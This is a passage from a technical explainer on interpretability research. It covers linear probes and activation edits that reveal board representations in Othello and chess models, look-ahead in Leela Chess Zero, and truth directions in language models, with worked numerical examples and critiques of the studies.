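### "Mine" and "yours"

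The linear probes had failed because of the labels, not because the board representation was "nonlinear in an essential way", as Li and colleagues concluded. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg took the same network and relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

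Two Othello moves show the difference between labelling discs by colour and labelling them "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player to move. A game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black opens at C5, which traps the disc on D5 and turns it black. White moves next, so the black disc on D5 is now "yours" and the white disc on E4 is "mine". White replies at C4, which turns D4 white. Now Black is to move, so D5 has become "mine" and E4 has become "yours", although neither disc changed colour on White's move.

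Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first is 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and the second is 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The black disc on D5 gives (−1, −1) after the first move and (1, 1) after the second. The white disc on E4 gives (1, −1) and then (−1, 1). As in the earlier example of square F5, no straight line separates the black points from the white ones, so only a nonlinear probe can recover the colour.

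With the new labels, a linear probe classified 90.9% of squares correctly after the first layer and 99.6% after the seventh, while linear probes using the old labels never exceeded 75%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu got almost the same figures when they used the same relabelling on a network they had trained themselves (*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, 2023).

The new directions also made editing simpler. To change a square from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added that square's "mine" vector to the activation at each layer, instead of making repeated small adjustments. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Pushing a square towards "empty" erased its disc and left 0.02 errors. Further support came from some attention heads (the units that carry information between positions in the sequence), which drew only on every second move, and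 so only on one player's moves.

The relative code makes sense for this task because a network that stores discs as "mine" and "yours" can use the same trapping rule for both players. If it stored them as black and white, it would need two versions of the rule or an extra step.

A probe can therefore fail because the researcher has chosen the wrong categories, even when the information is present in a simple form. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. In their example, a network computing gravity stores the square of the distance between two objects, which one person might call a nonlinear code for distance and another a linear code for squared distance. The researchers had reason to doubt a probe with 20% error because they knew the network played Othello almost perfectly. The mistake would be harder to notice with a concept like truth or harm,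 because nobody can list the right answers for every input.

### Two networks and their use of the board

Both of Li and colleagues' networks represent the board, although the championship network's version is less accurate. To compare how they use it, the researchers produced latent saliency maps, which show how much each square contributes to a predicted move. They recorded the probability $p_0$ of the predicted move, edited the internal state of one square $s$, and recorded the new probability $p_s$. The square's saliency is

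$$S_s = p_0 - p_s$$

If the network gives a move a probability of 0.30 and editing D4 lowers it to 0.05, D4 has a saliency of 0.25 for that move. Repeating the edit for every square produces a saliency map of the board.

In the network trained on random games, the high-saliency squares were almost exactly those that made the move legal. Li and colleagues remark that an experienced Othello player might guess that network's goal from the saliency maps alone. In the network trained on championship games, the squares that made the move legal also tended to have high saliency, but so did many others. The researchers connect this with expert play, which depends on features of the whole board.

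The maps show which parts of the position affect the output, and this narrows down what training rewarded. The championship maps would be hard to explain if the network computed only which moves are legal. But a network trained on the moves of people trying to lose would also need to compute more than legality, and its maps might be just as spread out. To tell the two networks apart, one would have to check whether they favour moves that lead to wins. Even then, a system that predicts good players' moves and a system with the goal of winning could choose the same moves.

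The wider pattern may also have causes other than strategy. The best probe for the championship network misread 9.4% of squares, so edits based on it may have disturbed more than the intended square. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites evidence from Vafa and others that this network doesn't treat the same board as the same state. After one opening sequence, it predicts a next move that it rejects after a different sequence that leads to the same position. It also produces mostly invalid games if researchers replace even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games doesn't have these problems. Some of the extra saliency may therefore come from unreliable associations rather than strategy.

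### When the board is not the whole explanation

If the network always computed the whole board before using it to find legal moves, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where their probes read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer where applying the network's final step would give the right set of moves. From about move 30, halfway through a game, the moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on.

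The researchers considered whether their test was too strict, since a network may not need every square. They tried requiring only 90% of the squares, and then only the squares that made each move legal, and saw the same trend. They suggest this is because the task gets easier as the board fills up. Few squares are empty by then and a larger share of those are legal moves, so the network could rely on a shortcut, such as checking whether an empty square has opposing discs around it.

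However, the network keeps using the board. When Nanda and colleagues edited positions after move 30, the average error fell from 1.99 to 0.11. The shortcuts and the board seem to contribute together, or the early layers may make a rough prediction that later layers refine. The board reading also becomes less accurate near the end of the game, and it isn't clear whether a perfect board is no longer necessary or is hard for the network to compute.

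Hazineh and colleagues edited only one layer at a time and found tighter limits, with edits working mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect on the predicted moves, even though the linear probe was close to its best there, probably because the network had already used the board information by then. Editing a single layer may also explain the weaker effects late in the game, since Nanda and colleagues found that an edit has to cover enough layers to change the output.

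The researchers also trained a network with one layer and one attention head. It chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of the larger network. But editing the board in one-layer networks did not change their moves as expected, so these networks did not appear to use it. A network with four layers and a single attention head used its board much as the eight-layer network did.

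### A bag of local rules

A transformer can't easily track an Othello game the way a programmer would, by storing the board and updating it after each move. A full game can take 60 updates, each depending on the one before, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers to compute the current position from the moves.

According to one influential account, dating from 2024, the network works out the board state with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule in a second-layer neuron. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the network's reading of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player owning them. This is a good guess, but the rule doesn't depend on who owned those discs or what is on D4.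 If A4 was legal because of discs in another direction, the guess may be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it. Board readings improve steadily from layer to layer, which is consistent with this account.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron in the MLPs, they trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether E2 is "mine". In the sixth layer, these trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced such neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

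A more precise test targeted one pattern at a time. A move to H3, for example, might be legal because of discs along a diagonal or along a row. The researchers turned off the neurons whose trees responded to one pattern, then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. For the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the targeted positions and 0.76% of the others. The neurons therefore help the model identify legal moves in the way their trees describe. But in more than nine out of ten targeted positions, the move kept at least 1% of its original probability, which the researchers take as a sign that they are missing other mechanisms.

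Over half of the neurons in that layer don't fit a short rule, though some may follow rules too long for a four-level tree. Singh and colleagues also point to circuits, studied by Maar (2025), that carry changes of ownership across the board from move to move. They describe these circuits as not rule-based.

There is also more order in how the network stores the board than a pile of unrelated rules would suggest. A standard set of linear probes has a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of a square and a state. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that instead learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each of "mine", "yours" and "empty". It converts the activation into a matrix $B$ and scores each combination as

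$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B\, f_c$$

The probe uses the same three state vectors for all 64 squares. It represents each square with 52 numbers and each state with two, and it reached 99% accuracy using 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probes. The square vectors also formed a surface on which the board's rows and columns were visible, although the probe had no information about where the squares were. When the researchers used the probe to change discs, even several at once, the network made close to zero errors.

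Lee and colleagues recovered the ordinary linear directions from their probe and suggest that such directions may be projections of a richer structure. The recovery was nearly perfect for a version of the probe with 64 numbers per square, but that version can reproduce any set of linear probes, so the match is weak evidence for this idea.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained small transformers on several games that resemble Othello but have different rules. The networks used a shared representation of the board. Probes trained on one game could edit the board representation in another nearly as well as probes trained on that game. When two games differed only in the names of the moves, a single rotation of the activations converted one game's representation into the other's across layers. So a network's representation of the board is more general than the sequences of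 moves in its training data.

A network could still calculate the board with local rules, using thousands of them to fill in one well-organised board. Heuristics and algorithms are also not sharply distinct, since a simple program that checks every square in turn would look like a collection of separate local checks if a machine ran them all at once. Anyone reading the board needs the rules to cover unusual positions. If they don't, the network's board will be wrong in those positions, and an accurate probe will report the wrong board.

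Cao and colleagues studied the rules of the game more directly by giving Othello-GPT games that contained illegal moves. They trained linear probes to recognise moves onto occupied squares, moves that trapped nothing and moves made out of turn. The probes could separate these from legal moves and from one another. They also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures the distance between activations at successive moves and compares the distances before and after the move in question. Its AUROC was about 0.68 for illegal moves in general, 0.76 for moves that trapped nothing and 0.60 for moves onto occupied squares. Applying it after a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features of which few are active at once, raised the overall figure to about 0.75. Illegal moves evidently change the activations in a detectable way, but Cao and colleagues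 leave open whether the network uses this information.

### The same game in seven language models

Othello-GPT is a small network designed for research, but Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven existing kinds of language model on the game, including GPT-2, T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they predicted two moves in a row, their error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello, particularly when they had few games to learn from.

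The researchers were concerned that probes can pick up accidental correlations, so they also looked for a linear map that would turn one model's activations into another's. In the supervised version, they fitted the map using activations from both models at the same points in the same games. In the unsupervised version, they used two unpaired collections of activations. They trained one network to tell the mapped activations from the real ones while adjusting the map to make this harder, then refined the map with a further procedure.

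After unsupervised matching, the average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 72.6% to 97.2%. Yuan and Søgaard take this as stronger support for a learned board than the earlier probes gave. They report in their abstract up to 99% accuracy in unsupervised "grounding", meaning that a model trained only on moves can identify the right places on a board. But the matching compares models only with each other, not with a board, so a high score shows that two models organise games in similar ways but not what they have in common. It could be the position, or partly something simpler, such as the number of moves played.

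This doubt is more serious because the compared models were trained on only 20,000 games. BART and Mistral had the highest similarity on random games, 97.2%, but after that much training they chose illegal moves 31.7% and 34.4% of the time, so whatever they shared wasn't enough to follow the rules reliably. In several pairs, the unsupervised map also scored higher than the one learned from matching positions, which is odd if the score measures agreement about positions. The study shows convincingly that many kinds of language model can learn Othello, but the probes and edits on Othello-GPT are still better evidence that language models represent the board.

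### A chess model that estimates its players' skill

The championship network left some doubt about whether a model can learn to represent the board reliably from human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the network had seen too few games. He trained models on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the main Othello championship collection. The models learned to predict the text of each game one character at a time. The larger model, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish.

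A linear probe classified each square as one of 13 options (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour). It was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. To test whether the model used this board, Karvonen found a piece the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's vector from the activations, leaving the written record of the game unchanged. The edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92%. The unedited model's share was low largely because it often moved the missing piece. The errors that remained after the edit may be partly side effects, since deleting one pawn also made the other pawns less distinct in the model's representation of the board.

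Human games also contain information about the people playing them. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players with Elo ratings (a standard measure of playing strength) below 1550 from those above 2050. The probe was correct 90.5% of the time on the trained model and 69.3% on an untrained one. Nobody had given the model any ratings, but an estimate of skill helps it predict the next move because strong and weak players choose different moves.

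Karvonen then averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak players, and used the difference as a "skill vector". Adding it to the model's activations raised the win rate from 69.6% to 72.3% in ordinary games, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 11.9%. Adding it had a larger effect in games that began with 20 random moves, raising the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. A possible reason is that random moves resemble weak play, so the model continues the game as weak players would unless the edit raises its estimate of their skill.

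This makes it harder to infer a system's goal from how well it plays. Someone who saw only the improved results might think the model had started trying harder to win. On Karvonen's explanation, the model is still predicting the next character, and the edit has changed its belief about who is playing. When a system predicts people, its beliefs about their ability or aims can affect its behaviour much as a goal of its own would.

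### Future moves in Leela

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine, designed to win, that combines a neural network with a separate program for searching through possible moves. The network receives the current position as input, so there is no hidden board to decode. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search and asked whether it works out future moves internally before choosing the next one.

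"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, each with one best line of play. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. A player who saw no further than the first move would have little reason to give up the knight. If Leela looks ahead, the square h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move.

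Leela has a separate activation for each square, so the researchers could test this with activation patching. They altered each puzzle slightly, in a way that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied one square's activation from the altered puzzle into a run on the original. In the tenth layer, copying the square where the third move lands reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, had an average effect of only 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

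Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting the single number that controls this link to zero reduced the log-odds of the best move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a large effect for one of about 1.5 million such numbers. A simple probe given the square where the first move would land predicted where the third would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

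The evidence that Leela represents future moves in these puzzles is strong, but the puzzles are unusual. Many involve sacrifices, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. The researchers followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several lines, as a search would. They also don't claim that it looks ahead in ordinary positions.

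It is also unclear whether what they decoded is a belief. "The rook will go to h4" is a prediction about the game, but Leela chooses White's next moves, so it could equally be a plan. The best third move depends on what counts as a good result, unlike the colour of a disc in Othello, which is the same whatever a player wants. There would be no reason to expect a network trained to lose to represent the rook on h4 in the same position. Decoding Leela's future moves therefore reveals something about its goal as well as its beliefs.

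The opponent's reply would be a clearer case of belief, because Leela can predict it but can't choose it. But the square of that reply, the second move, was not as important in the patching experiments. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in most of these puzzles to need much processing, or that hiding the best reply may not make the first move look any worse.

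## Truth directions found with labelled statements

Researchers who want to know whether a language model represents a sentence as true need labels from people, because no program can label sentences in general the way one can label every square of an Othello position from the rules. They collect statements that people agree are true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", run them through the model and train a probe to separate the activations on true statements from those on false ones. Since the labels reflect what people know, the method assumes that the model's own assessment matches them closely enough for a probe to learn it.

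*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) describes how Azaria and Mitchell (2023) fed a language model true and false statements on various topics, one at a time, and recorded its activations at an internal layer. An MLP trained on these activations classified statements with high accuracy, which suggested that the model represents whether what it reads is true. But all the training statements were affirmative, and Levinstein and Herrmann found that the classifier failed on statements containing "not". A probe can do well on held-out statements from one dataset by tracking any feature that correlates with truth in that dataset.

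### Simple statements and where to read them

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tried to rule out such substitutes by carefully controlling the statements. They used three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and wrote statements that the models were very likely to understand. One collection places cities in countries ("The city of Baghdad is in China"), another translates Spanish words, and others compare two numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). They also negated the city and translation statements with "not", and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". To make the false city statements, they drew each wrong country in proportion to how often it appeared in the true statements, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be false than any other.

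Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to find where the models hold information about a statement's truth. They gave a model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and copied in activations from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago". Copying had a large effect on the answer at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement including its full stop, and the last position, where the model is about to answer. The activations on the city's name probably represent the city, and those at the last position already encode the answer, so the end of the statement is the likely place for a judgement about the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained their probes there, using bare statements with no request to judge them.

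### The difference between two averages

Their preferred method is very simple. They average the activations on all true statements to get $\mu^+$, average those on all false statements to get $\mu^-$, and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Suppose that four true statements have the activations (4, 1), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (0, −1), and four false ones have (0, 1), (−2, 1), (−2, −1) and (−4, −1). The averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so their difference, $\theta$, is (4, 0). But the activations also vary for reasons unrelated to truth, and within each group the two numbers tend to rise and fall together. As a result, the true statement at (0, −1) and the false one at (0, 1) both score 0 along $\theta$, so $\theta$ doesn't separate them.

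Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, finds the boundary that best separates the examples. Here, the result is the direction (1, −1), which scores every true statement positive and every false one negative. It is the better classifier because it tilts away from the unrelated variation, but this means it no longer points from the average false statement to the average true one.

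Marks and Tegmark can make the same correction without losing $\theta$. For new statements of the same kind as the training ones, their probe computes

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together around their group's average. In the example,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

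which is the direction that logistic regression found. For statements of a different kind, where the unrelated variation may be different too, they use $\theta$ alone.

### Transfer between topics

A direction that represents truth should work on topics it was not trained on. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on number comparisons, using both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the two larger models, these probes classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, whichever training method they used. The number comparisons and the translations have almost nothing in common except that their statements are true or false. Transfer was worse in the smallest model.

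Training probes on statements together with their opposites usually helped. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false "larger than" statements separated along the opposite direction to true and false "smaller than" statements, as they would if the model mainly represented whether the first number was bigger. A bigger first number makes a "larger than" statement true but a "smaller than" statement false, so a probe trained on both can't rely on that property. In the largest model, both collections separated along a common direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract properties, which could include truth.

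The most obvious alternative explanation for a truth direction is that it might track plausibility, since a language model is trained mainly to predict likely text. For affirmative statements, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the largest model assigned to it was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations. For negated statements, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false.

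Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on 10,000 passages that made no factual claim and ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These plausibility probes did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on collections where true statements tend to be unlikely. The models therefore represent something about truth beyond how likely the text is.

### Making a model treat false statements as true

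To test whether the models use these directions, Marks and Tegmark showed them two labelled examples and a new Spanish translation, and asked whether it was true. They added $\theta$ to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it at the end of a true one, and measured how far the answer moved. The score is

$$\frac{D^-_{\text{edited}} - D^-}{D^+ - D^-}$$

where $D$ is the probability of answering "TRUE" minus the probability of answering "FALSE", averaged over true statements for $D^+$ and false ones for $D^-$. If $D$ is normally 0.7 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and the edit raises the false ones to 0.4, the score is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. A score of 0 means that the edit did nothing, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it does genuine true ones. The score for edits in the other direction works the same way.

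| Training text | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Numbers, larger and smaller | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Numbers, larger and smaller | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
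| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The difference in means usually had the larger effect, even though both kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. The invented example suggests why. Adding (4, 0) moves the average false statement exactly onto the average true one. Adding (2, −2) changes the logistic probe's score by the same amount, but moves the average false statement to (0, −2). The probe scores that point like an average true statement, but the activation has moved only halfway along the truth direction, to a place where no true statement lies.

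Directions trained on likely and unlikely text are poor at separating true statements from false ones, yet adding one of them moved the smaller model 70% of the way from "FALSE" to "TRUE" (last row of the table). Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happened because truth and probability are so closely correlated in the Spanish translations. All the interventions used those translations, so flipping the model's answers does not by itself show that a direction represents truth rather than plausibility. Showing that it represents truth requires both the interventions and the transfer tests, particularly those on negated statements.

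### Truth and polarity

Probes trained on affirmative statements do more than get worse on negated ones. At some layers, they label nearly all of them the wrong way round. Bürger and colleagues explain this with two directions. They took statements on six topics, including chemical symbols, animals and the home countries of inventors, and negated each one. They then approximated the activation on a statement as

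$$\hat{a} = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for that topic and sentence form, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$, the polarity, is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ does so only when the statement is affirmative. With negated statements it runs the opposite way, towards the false ones. Both were estimated by least squares, to bring $\hat{a}$ as close as possible to the real activations.

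For example, let $t_G$ = (2, 0) and $t_P$ = (0, 3), and subtract the average $\mu$ from every activation. "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'" is false and affirmative, so $\tau$ = −1 and $p$ = 1, and its activation is (−2, −3). "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'" is true and negated, so $\tau$ = 1 and $p$ = −1, and its activation is (2, −3).

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction $t_G + t_P$ = (2, 3), because the two always change together in its training data. It gives the affirmative sentence a score of −4 − 9 = −13 and correctly classifies it as false. It gives the negated sentence a score of 4 − 9 = −5 and wrongly classifies it as false too. Along $t_G$ alone, the scores are −4 and 4, so both classifications are correct. A probe trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements learns $t_G$, because the contributions of $t_P$ cancel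 out.

The two sentences in the example have the same second number. The product $\tau p$ is 1 whenever the claim without "not" would be true, so $t_P$ could simply track whether the things named in the sentence belong together. Marks and Tegmark had suggested that "close association", as between Beijing and China, might mislead a probe in this way.

In LLaMA3-8B, $t_G$ separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. Two directions were still enough when Bürger and colleagues added statements joined by "and" or "or" and statements in German, and the same pattern appeared in Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Mistral models. On topics left out of training, a classifier built from $t_G$ and a polarity direction was 93.9% accurate. Ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements reached 94.6%, so most of the benefit on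 new topics seems to come from the mixture. The two-direction classifier did better than logistic regression on "and" and "or" statements.

The two directions do not capture everything in the activations that correlates with truth. When the researchers removed both, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. Each topic seems to have its own features that correlate with truth, and a probe trained on one topic can learn them. Bürger and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations along $t_G$ or $t_P$ changes what the models say.

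### The direction changes from layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues used LLaMA3-8B's activations at layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the two-direction account fits only one stage of the model's processing. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third. By layer 16, $t_G$ accounted for more than $t_P$, whose share was falling.

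The failure on negated statements depends on the layer. A probe trained on affirmative city statements was almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, however, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. From the middle layers on, probes trained on the same data handled negation well. The same change occurs in the worked example if $t_P$ shrinks from (0, 3) to (0, 1). The affirmative direction becomes (2, 1), the negated sentence about "dos" moves to (2, −1), and its score is now 3, which is correct. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar shift in their 13-billion-parameter model, where plain and negated city statements separated in opposite directions in early layers and in the same direction in later ones.

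A high score on statements like the training ones is a poor guide to which layer to use. The probe had already reached its highest score on such statements at layer 4, where it was probably detecting whether a city and a country belong together.

### Harder statements

Most of this evidence comes from facts that a model can recall in one step. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that require counting or arithmetic. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" requires only that both cities are in France, and a probe trained on such statements had an AUROC of nearly 1. On statements listing five cities, a probe trained on these longer statements reached only about 0.82, and one trained on the two-city statements reached 0.57, little better than guessing. Almost all of the drop came with the third city, when the model first has to count.

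Arithmetic showed the same pattern. True and false sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, were separable at layer 25, but a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The direction for arithmetic also appeared in later layers than the one for simple facts, probably because calculating the answer takes more layers.

It's hard to say whether the probes or the models caused these failures. The false sums were wrong by at most ten, and a model of this size may not be able to solve (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) without writing down intermediate steps. If the model doesn't know whether a sum is correct, no probe can recover that from its activations. Poulis and colleagues argue that ignorance can't explain the failure to transfer to five-city statements, since a probe trained on those statements does find a signal. This is a fair point, but with an AUROC of 0.82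 the model could still be unsure of many answers, and they did not compare the probes with the models' own answers.

Training probes on more varied data may partly fix their poor transfer between tasks. Poulis and colleagues cite 2024 work by Liu and others, in which probes trained on one task failed on others but transferred better after training on more than 40 datasets.

### Asking the model to judge

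The text around a statement also affects the direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, probes trained with the question were almost at right angles to probes trained without it. Probes trained with differently worded questions pointed in similar directions.

The question also made some probes more general. A probe trained on bare two-operation sums transferred only weakly to simple facts about cities, but with a question it reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on them. Replacing the question with a line of nonsense ("Green table running bright") also shifted the direction, but by less, and did not improve transfer in the same way. The question may help because a request to judge leads the model to compute correctness in a more uniform format across subjects. The benefit was less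 consistent across model families, and in the Gemma models it appeared mainly in probes trained on counting.

A probe fitted to bare statements may misclassify the same statements in a conversation, so users need to check its accuracy on the kind of prompt they plan to use it with.

### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

All the probes so far assign every statement to one of two groups, even when the model has no information about whether it is true. To study this, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, built three datasets on cities, medicines and word meanings. Each contains true statements, false statements, and statements about things they invented, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

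The researchers added a way to abstain to two-way probes, including the difference in means and Bürger and colleagues' classifier. They counted a statement as "neither" if the method did not select exactly one of "true" and "false" at a chosen level of confidence. The probes still often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. When applied to every token of a sentence, the probes also confidently classified fragments such as "the city of", before the sentence had made a claim.

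Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe learns three directions, each of which separates one class from the other two. It reads every token in a statement and learns which ones carry the signal, whereas most earlier probes read only the last token. It transferred better to new topics than the other probes. Its directions for "true" and "false" were far from opposite. Their effective rank, which would be 1 if they lay on the same line and 2 if they were at right angles and equally long, averaged 1.93.

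Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that the models don't represent truth and falsehood as two ends of one scale, but this result could partly come from the way they trained the probe. Suppose that true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" ones at (0, 3), so that true and false are exact opposites. The direction from the average of the other two classes to the true statements is (1.5, −1.5), and the corresponding direction for the false statements is (−1.5, −1.5). These directions are at right angles because the "neither" class shifts both of them downwards. The high effective rank is therefore good evidence that the "neither" statements lie off the line between true and false, but weaker evidence that true and false are not opposites.

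A probe could also recognise the "neither" statements by their made-up names, which are unfamiliar strings of letters, without detecting that the model lacks information. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these statements need further validation as stand-ins for what models don't know. Statements about real but obscure facts would be a harder test.

Their intervention tested a different effect from Marks and Tegmark's. They shifted the activation just before the end of a statement, for example after "The city of Riga is in", and checked whether this changed the probability of the correct ending more than that of a random one. On a standardised scale, their probe's "true" direction had an effect of 0.44, Bürger and colleagues' classifier 0.41 and the difference in means only 0.16. The difference in means had done best when the model had to label a finished statement. A direction that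 strongly affects how a model labels statements may therefore have much less effect on how it completes them.

### What the model knows

Human labels are a good substitute for a model's beliefs only if the model has learned the facts. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, an independent study of 14 small models, Vicidomini (2026) tested the models' factual knowledge by having each one complete 200 sentences from the CounterFact dataset. The models completed only 26% to 42% of them correctly.

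Vicidomini then compared a full linear probe with a single axis. To find the axis, he paired sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracted one activation from the other, and took the main direction of these differences. Swapping the sentences in a pair only reverses the sign of the difference, so the axis does not depend on which sentence is labelled true. The method needs labels only to decide which end of the axis means "true".

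The table gives the AUROC of both methods for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Statements | Single axis | Full linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 |

Vicidomini interprets the gap between the columns as a sign of how many dimensions truth takes up. The measurements don't support Vicidomini's claim that, within each model family, the gap shrinks as the model knows more. The two Llama models fit the claim, with the gap falling from 0.141 to 0.118, and the Qwen models roughly fit it. But the Gemma model that knew slightly less had a gap of 0.007, while the other had a gap of 0.098, and the Granite model that knew more also had a slightly larger gap. Many of the differences are about as small as the sampling error of 0.022 that Vicidomini gives for a single score.

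More evidence supports a simpler pattern, in which the single axis separates true from false statements better in models that have learned more of the facts. This generally held in the Qwen, Llama and Granite families, but the Gemma models were again an exception. When a truth direction performs poorly, the model may just not have learned the facts.

The effect is clearer on the mixed collection in the last row, where the full probe did almost as well as on CounterFact alone but the single axis fell to 0.638. Different kinds of facts seem to have somewhat different truth directions, so a single axis can only approximate them. Vicidomini fitted separate axes for 33 relations, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer, and found that the pattern of angles between the axes was similar across all 14 models.

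The study also replicates the failure on negated statements in a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. An axis fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general truth direction reached 0.954 on the negated statements.

The result depended on ending each sentence with a full stop. Without one, the last token was the answer itself, and the axis partly reflected which word that was. The average gap between the axis and the full probe then fell from 0.094 to 0.016, which would have made truth look one-dimensional in every model.

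### Rival readings

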